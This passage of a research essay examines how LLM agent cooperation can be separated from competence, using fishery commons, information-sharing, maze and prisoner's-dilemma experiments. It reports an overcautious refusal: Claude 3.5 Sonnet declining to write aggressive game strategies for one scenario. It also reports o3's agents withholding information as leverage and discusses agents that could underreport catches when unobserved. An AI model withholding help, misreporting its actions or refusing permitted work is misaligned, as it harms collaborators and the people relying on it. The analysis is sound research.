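| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Ten of the twelve differences have confidence intervals entirely above zero. The exceptions are Qwen-3-32B's results for attitude and influence. For GPT-4.1, a few lines about relationships changed the score by about 81 points without changing the model's arithmetic, the rules of the game or the opportunity to talk.

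In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same when the prompt described positive relationships as when it mentioned none, so friendliness added little and the drop in its scores came from hostility. Llama-3.3-70B gained substantially from positive relationships in several versions, by as much as 41 points. The friendly prompt contained no help with the calculation, so the model must already have had enough skill to do better than it did by default.

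In 11 of 12 comparisons, stating that all relationships were neutral produced a lower score than not mentioning relationships. A single survival score therefore depends partly on wording that does not affect the task's difficulty.

These results show that skill alone does not determine the score, but they are compatible with a more careful version of the competence explanation. An agent told that its neighbours are hostile may expect them to overfish, and a selfish planner with that expectation should take what it can before the fish run out. Low trust would have a similar effect, because a promise to catch only 10 tons is useless if nobody believes it. The agents may also have been following an instruction to act on the relationships they were given.

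Researchers could test the first of these possibilities by asking each agent, before it fishes, how much it expects the others to catch. If hostile prompts still increased catches among agents with the same expectations, a changed forecast could not explain the increase.

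## Cooperative disposition and the tests that isolate it

A survival score can't show whether agents kept their lake full out of goodwill or self-interest. A thought experiment with two kinds of agent shows how misleading the score can be and which changes to the game would help tell these motives apart.

### A selfish planner and a willing agent

A thought experiment places two groups of five agents in the fishery of Piatti and colleagues. The first group are planners, who care only about their own catch and always work out correctly how to increase it. The second are willing agents, who want everyone to do well and would give up income for it, but can't work out how fast the fish grow back.

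The planners are selfish, but they value future catches enough to prefer a steady income to one large haul, so they settle on 10 tons each per month. Their lake lasts all twelve months, which gives them a survival rate of 100%, and each of them catches 120 tons. The willing agents are generous and also agree on equal shares, but they guess that 12 tons each is safe. Their lake falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and they empty it in the third month, which gives them a survival rate of zero. Each of them catches 32 tons in total.

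Now suppose the planners read in the prompt that fishing ends after the twelfth month. Any fish left after that are worthless to them, so in the last month all five ask for everything and get 20 tons each. In the eleventh month, a ton that Luke leaves in the lake becomes two tons, but he can expect only a fifth of them, or 0.4 tons. He gets more by taking the ton at once, and so do the other four. The same calculation applies in every earlier month. If the planners all know this about one another, they empty the lake in the first month, and their survival rate falls from 100% to zero with no change in their motives or skill.

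The announcement gives the willing agents no reason to take more fish in the first eleven months. The twelfth month is less informative, because emptying a lake that nobody will use again harms no one if the agents share the fish fairly. A prisoner's dilemma avoids this complication, because defecting in the last round still harms the partner. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated to the end of that game and Gemini 3 Pro never did, a contrast that is easier to interpret than a final month's catch would be.

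Hiding the harvests is another way to remove a selfish reason for restraint. GovSim has a setting that stops the mayor from announcing what each agent caught, so a planner could take 20 tons and claim to have taken 10. But everyone still sees how many fish are left. If Luke takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each, the next month begins with 80 tons, and the others know that somebody overfished, but not who. Random variation in how fast the fish grow back would make a small excess much harder to notice.

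The simplest test pairs an agent with a helpless partner. Suppose Luke and Emma have a joint quota of 20 tons, Luke fishes first, and Emma gets whatever he leaves and has no way to complain or retaliate. If Luke plans only for his own gain, he takes all 20 tons, but if he is willing to cooperate, he takes 10, and he only has to halve 20 to work that out.

Some of these comparisons fail when a selfish agent is also bad at planning. Like a cooperative agent, it may behave the same after being told which month is the last, but only because it doesn't see what follows from the announcement. Steady behaviour is therefore evidence of goodwill only if the agent understands what it could gain by defecting. An experimenter can check this by asking the agent for the payoff of each option before it chooses. More exactly, cooperative disposition is an agent's tendency to keep cooperating after cooperation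 has stopped benefiting it, in situations it demonstrably understands.

### Whether disposition and competence can be separated

Arguably, no experiment can completely separate cooperative disposition from general capability. Sensible cooperators help those who help them and stop helping those who don't. This conditional cooperation requires an agent to remember who did what and judge whether a harmful move was deliberate. An agent that can do neither will cooperate poorly in this way, however willing it is.

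Mistakes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma show how closely the two are connected. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Each player's choice has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite by accident. If both players use tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, a single accident sets off a series of retaliations. In a long match, all four combinations of moves become equally common, so each player averages

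(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25

If both players forgive one defection in three, chosen at random, the average rises to about 2.74. It is hard to tell whether a player forgives this way out of goodwill or sound judgement.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write cooperative strategies for this game. Without accidents, each model's strategies earned almost exactly 3 points a round against one another. With accidents, GPT-4o's strategies earned 2.62 and Claude's earned 2.07, less than plain tit-for-tat would have. Both models had the same instruction, so at least part of the gap probably comes from how well their strategies dealt with accidents. When the researchers first described the dilemma as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, Claude's strategies earned 2.51.

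A single score can't measure disposition alone, but experimenters can compare the same agent in two situations that demand equal memory and judgement and differ only in the incentive. Jung and colleagues did this by making some choices public and others anonymous. Experimenters can also use tasks in which an agent has little need to judge its partners. If an agent loses nothing by helping, nobody can exploit it, and even an agent with a poor memory can safely help everyone.

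### Sharing information at no cost

Yadav and colleagues built such a task. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work at an imaginary company for twenty rounds. The program divides 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. A public directory lists which pieces each agent holds. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times.

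An agent earns 10,000 dollars for each completed task it submits. It earns nothing for sending information, but it also loses nothing, because it keeps its own copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. An agent that follows this instruction should always share, but one that ignores it and maximises only its own revenue has no direct reason to share or to refuse.

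The researchers estimated the highest score the agents could reasonably reach by writing a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as possible. An agent usually asks in one round and submits in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in ten of these two-round cycles. The program averaged 204.

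Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each under these rules, then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the program requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The researchers treat the first condition as a measure of cooperation and the second as a measure of competence. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

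| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

At baseline, o3 finished a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Models' baseline task counts correlated weakly with their Chatbot Arena ratings (0.16), and this estimate is very uncertain.

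The last two columns are more informative than the baseline. They correlate with each other at about −0.17, so models that did well when they only had to answer were not generally the ones that did well when they only had to ask and submit. The baseline correlates with both, at 0.62 and 0.55. If the columns measure what Yadav and colleagues intend, an ordinary group score combines two nearly unrelated qualities. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini have fairly similar baselines, but one is weaker at answering and the other at asking and submitting.

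### Withholding or overload

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information. When the program answered for them, all three completed more than 90% of the possible tasks, so they could evidently ask and submit. When the program did the asking, they completed less than 20%.

The conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. At baseline, its agents answered 94.6% of the requests they received, and the groups completed half of the possible tasks. Automating the requests should have made the work easier, but output fell by two thirds. The agents could withhold information just as freely before requests were automated, so a fixed unwillingness to share can't explain the drop.

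If an exchange needs both a good request and an answer, multiplying a model's two automated scores should give a rough estimate of its baseline. For six of the eight models, the product is within ten percentage points of the actual baseline. The product is 16% for o3-mini, whose actual baseline is 50%, and 18% for GPT-5-mini, whose actual baseline is 39%. These two models performed far better in the ordinary game than we would expect from their supposed cooperation scores.

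One possible explanation is that the automated requests overwhelmed the agents. An agent with two tasks may need up to eight pieces, so even if every piece has a single holder, ten agents can generate nearly 80 requests in a round, and the program repeats requests for anything still missing. With requests automated, o3-mini's agents still answered 76.5% of them. But they submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they already had all four pieces, down from 95.4% at baseline, and failing to submit their own finished tasks is not a case of withholding pieces from others. GPT-5-mini's agents answered a larger share of requests than before, up from 45.4% to 65.0%, while their submission rate fell from 95.1% to 70.5%.

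The answer rates need some caution because they include pieces that agents sent without being asked, so unsolicited help can offset refusals. Elsewhere, the paper reports a rate of 70.5% for o3-mini in what appear to be the same baseline runs, which suggests a second way of counting.

Group size alone doesn't seem to overload o3-mini. Groups of twenty agents completed 47% of the possible tasks, not much less than groups of ten. The paper reports that the share of ready tasks submitted fell from 95.4% to 46.8%, but the second figure is the number of completed tasks divided by 400, so the apparent drop comes from comparing two different measures.

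A cleaner version of the experiment would limit automated requests to one or two per agent in each round and have the program submit every finished task. The agents would then decide only whether to answer. If o3-mini's output still stayed low, unwillingness to share would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Private thoughts and small payments

The prompt also asked agents to write private thoughts alongside their actions. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding, leverage or securing one's own needs first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini often used the language of trade.

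Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained such phrases, even though its groups did very badly in those runs, averaging 27 completed tasks compared with 103 at baseline. This fits overload better than deliberate withholding. For o3, the thoughts support the researchers' conclusion, but they also raise the possibility of a misunderstanding. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders always keep a copy of what they send, so this agent may have mistakenly thought it would lose whatever it shared.

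The prompt also asked agents to include their thoughts in the answer, and these thoughts may justify a choice after the fact instead of causing it. A search for fixed phrases misses any agent that withholds without saying so.

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. They explicitly told agents to request what they need, answer requests and submit at once. They paid 1,000 dollars for each piece an agent shared. And they hid the other agents' revenues, along with public system messages and the agent's own past thoughts. The table shows the change in completed tasks relative to the baseline.

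| Model | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

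The researchers expected payments to help models that lack willingness and instructions to help models that lack competence. Only o3 gained more from the payment than from the instructions. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the researchers also classify as unwilling, gained more from the instructions. This comparison doesn't neatly separate lack of willingness from lack of competence either, because the instructions include an order to share.

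Even o3's improvement has more than one source. With the payment for sharing, its agents answered 68.6% of requests instead of 60.1%, but the share of ready tasks they submitted rose much more, from 44.6% to 77.4%. It isn't obvious why paying agents to share should make them submit their own work. Perhaps quicker sharing left them less occupied with bargaining.

Of the three models, o3 is the most plausible case of withholding. It described the strategy in its thoughts, and it performed much better when sharing was rewarded. But a selfish planner would have answered requests from the start, because an agent loses nothing by sharing, and agents who receive help may be readier to give it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents sometimes gave this reason, writing that they would answer requests first "to build goodwill".

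The free-sharing game can identify agents that fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping, but it can't distinguish a generous agent from a calculating or merely obedient one. An agent that shares in this game might stop as soon as sharing reduced its own payoff.

### Replacing one agent with a greedy newcomer

The greedy newcomer in GovSim had a different goal from its neighbours but ran on the same model, GPT-4o. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, or from eight runs in fifteen to five, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The newcomer had a clearer effect on how the agents shared the resource. Equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7, and the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8.

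In the fishery, the newcomer did less harm than the paper suggests. Piatti and colleagues compare an average catch of 81.0 tons with a newcomer to 108.8 tons without one, but the second figure is from GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's agents caught 71.4 tons each without the newcomer, so the average catch rose when it joined. The agents had been fishing so cautiously that a greedy newcomer could take more fish without destroying the stock.

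Greed may not be the only cause of these changes. The newcomer joined in the fourth month without having seen the first three, and any stranger might have disrupted the group's habits. Adding a newcomer with the ordinary prompt instead would show how much of the effect comes from greed. Even with that control, the experiment would measure how a group responds to a member prompted to be selfish, not how selfish GPT-4o is without such a prompt.

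### Comparing a group with an agent working alone

Solo baselines measure competence directly. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on mazes laid out on six-by-six grids. Each model first solved mazes alone with a complete map. It then worked alone with two partial maps, each hiding about half the squares, which together showed the whole maze. Finally, two copies of the model received one partial map each and had to talk to agree on every move.

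The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left to the goal. If the shortest route is eight steps and a pair gets stuck two steps from the goal, the pair scores 0.75.

About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with a complete map. Roughly a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial maps. Almost all of them did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves. In one failed conversation, two Grok 3 agents used the same pairs of numbers for different squares, because one gave the row first and the other the column.

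Both agents share a goal and neither gains by holding back, so the gap between solo and joint scores mainly reflects how well they communicate. Larger models and reasoning models tended to collaborate better, although Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3-mini. When o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model took over, the weaker model's pairs improved substantially. One clear message about how to name the squares could make up for much of the weaker model's difficulty.

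In the mazes, o3 was one of the better collaborators, and it began by explaining its coordinates and asking for the information it lacked. A general inability to communicate is therefore unlikely to explain its low score in Yadav and colleagues' free-sharing game. The difference might come from the game's larger group, or from the separate revenues that the agents could see.

The maze experiment can't measure disposition because it contains no conflict of interest, but its solo baseline would be useful in a commons game. If an agent had a lake to itself, it would harvest 50 tons a month whether it was a selfish planner or a generous one, since there would be nobody to exploit or protect. An agent that empties its own lake lacks competence, whatever its motives. If an agent manages its own lake well but its group destroys a shared one, poor arithmetic is not a good explanation. The remaining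 possibilities are selfishness, distrust and poor communication, which a solo baseline can't separate.

### Strategies written under assigned attitudes

Willis and colleagues varied attitude and, to some extent, skill. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each kind for each model and prompt style. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Because a program makes the moves, the model doesn't have to keep track of the game, and the researchers can inspect a strategy before it plays.

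Attitude had a large effect on cooperation. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in almost every round, while its aggressive strategies did so in 30% of rounds. The model was the same, so this difference comes from the instructions.

In one version, the models also criticised and rewrote their strategies before submitting them. The attitude stayed the same, but the strategies could become more competent. The table shows the average points per round when an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one.

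| Model and draft | Aggressive strategy | Cooperative opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first draft | 2.09 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o, revised | 2.57 | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first draft | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | 2.18 | 2.10 |

Revision raised the payoffs on both sides. Willis and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's improvement to more cooperation by the aggressive strategies. This comes close to demonstrating the competence explanation experimentally, since an aggressive player that thinks harder about a long game may cooperate more without becoming kinder. However, the cooperative opponents were also revised in the same way, so some of the change may be due to them.

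The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either have a bias towards cooperation or can't tell the two attitudes apart in this game. A third possible explanation is self-interest. In a match of 1,000 rounds, starting with cooperation and then reciprocating is a good way to earn points, so a model writing a neutral strategy has good reason to write one that looks cooperative.

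Assigning an attitude to a model tests how well it can carry out that disposition, but not which disposition it would have without the assignment. In one possible sign of its own preferences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which academic scientists could share their findings or hide them. The refusals stopped being a problem after the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.
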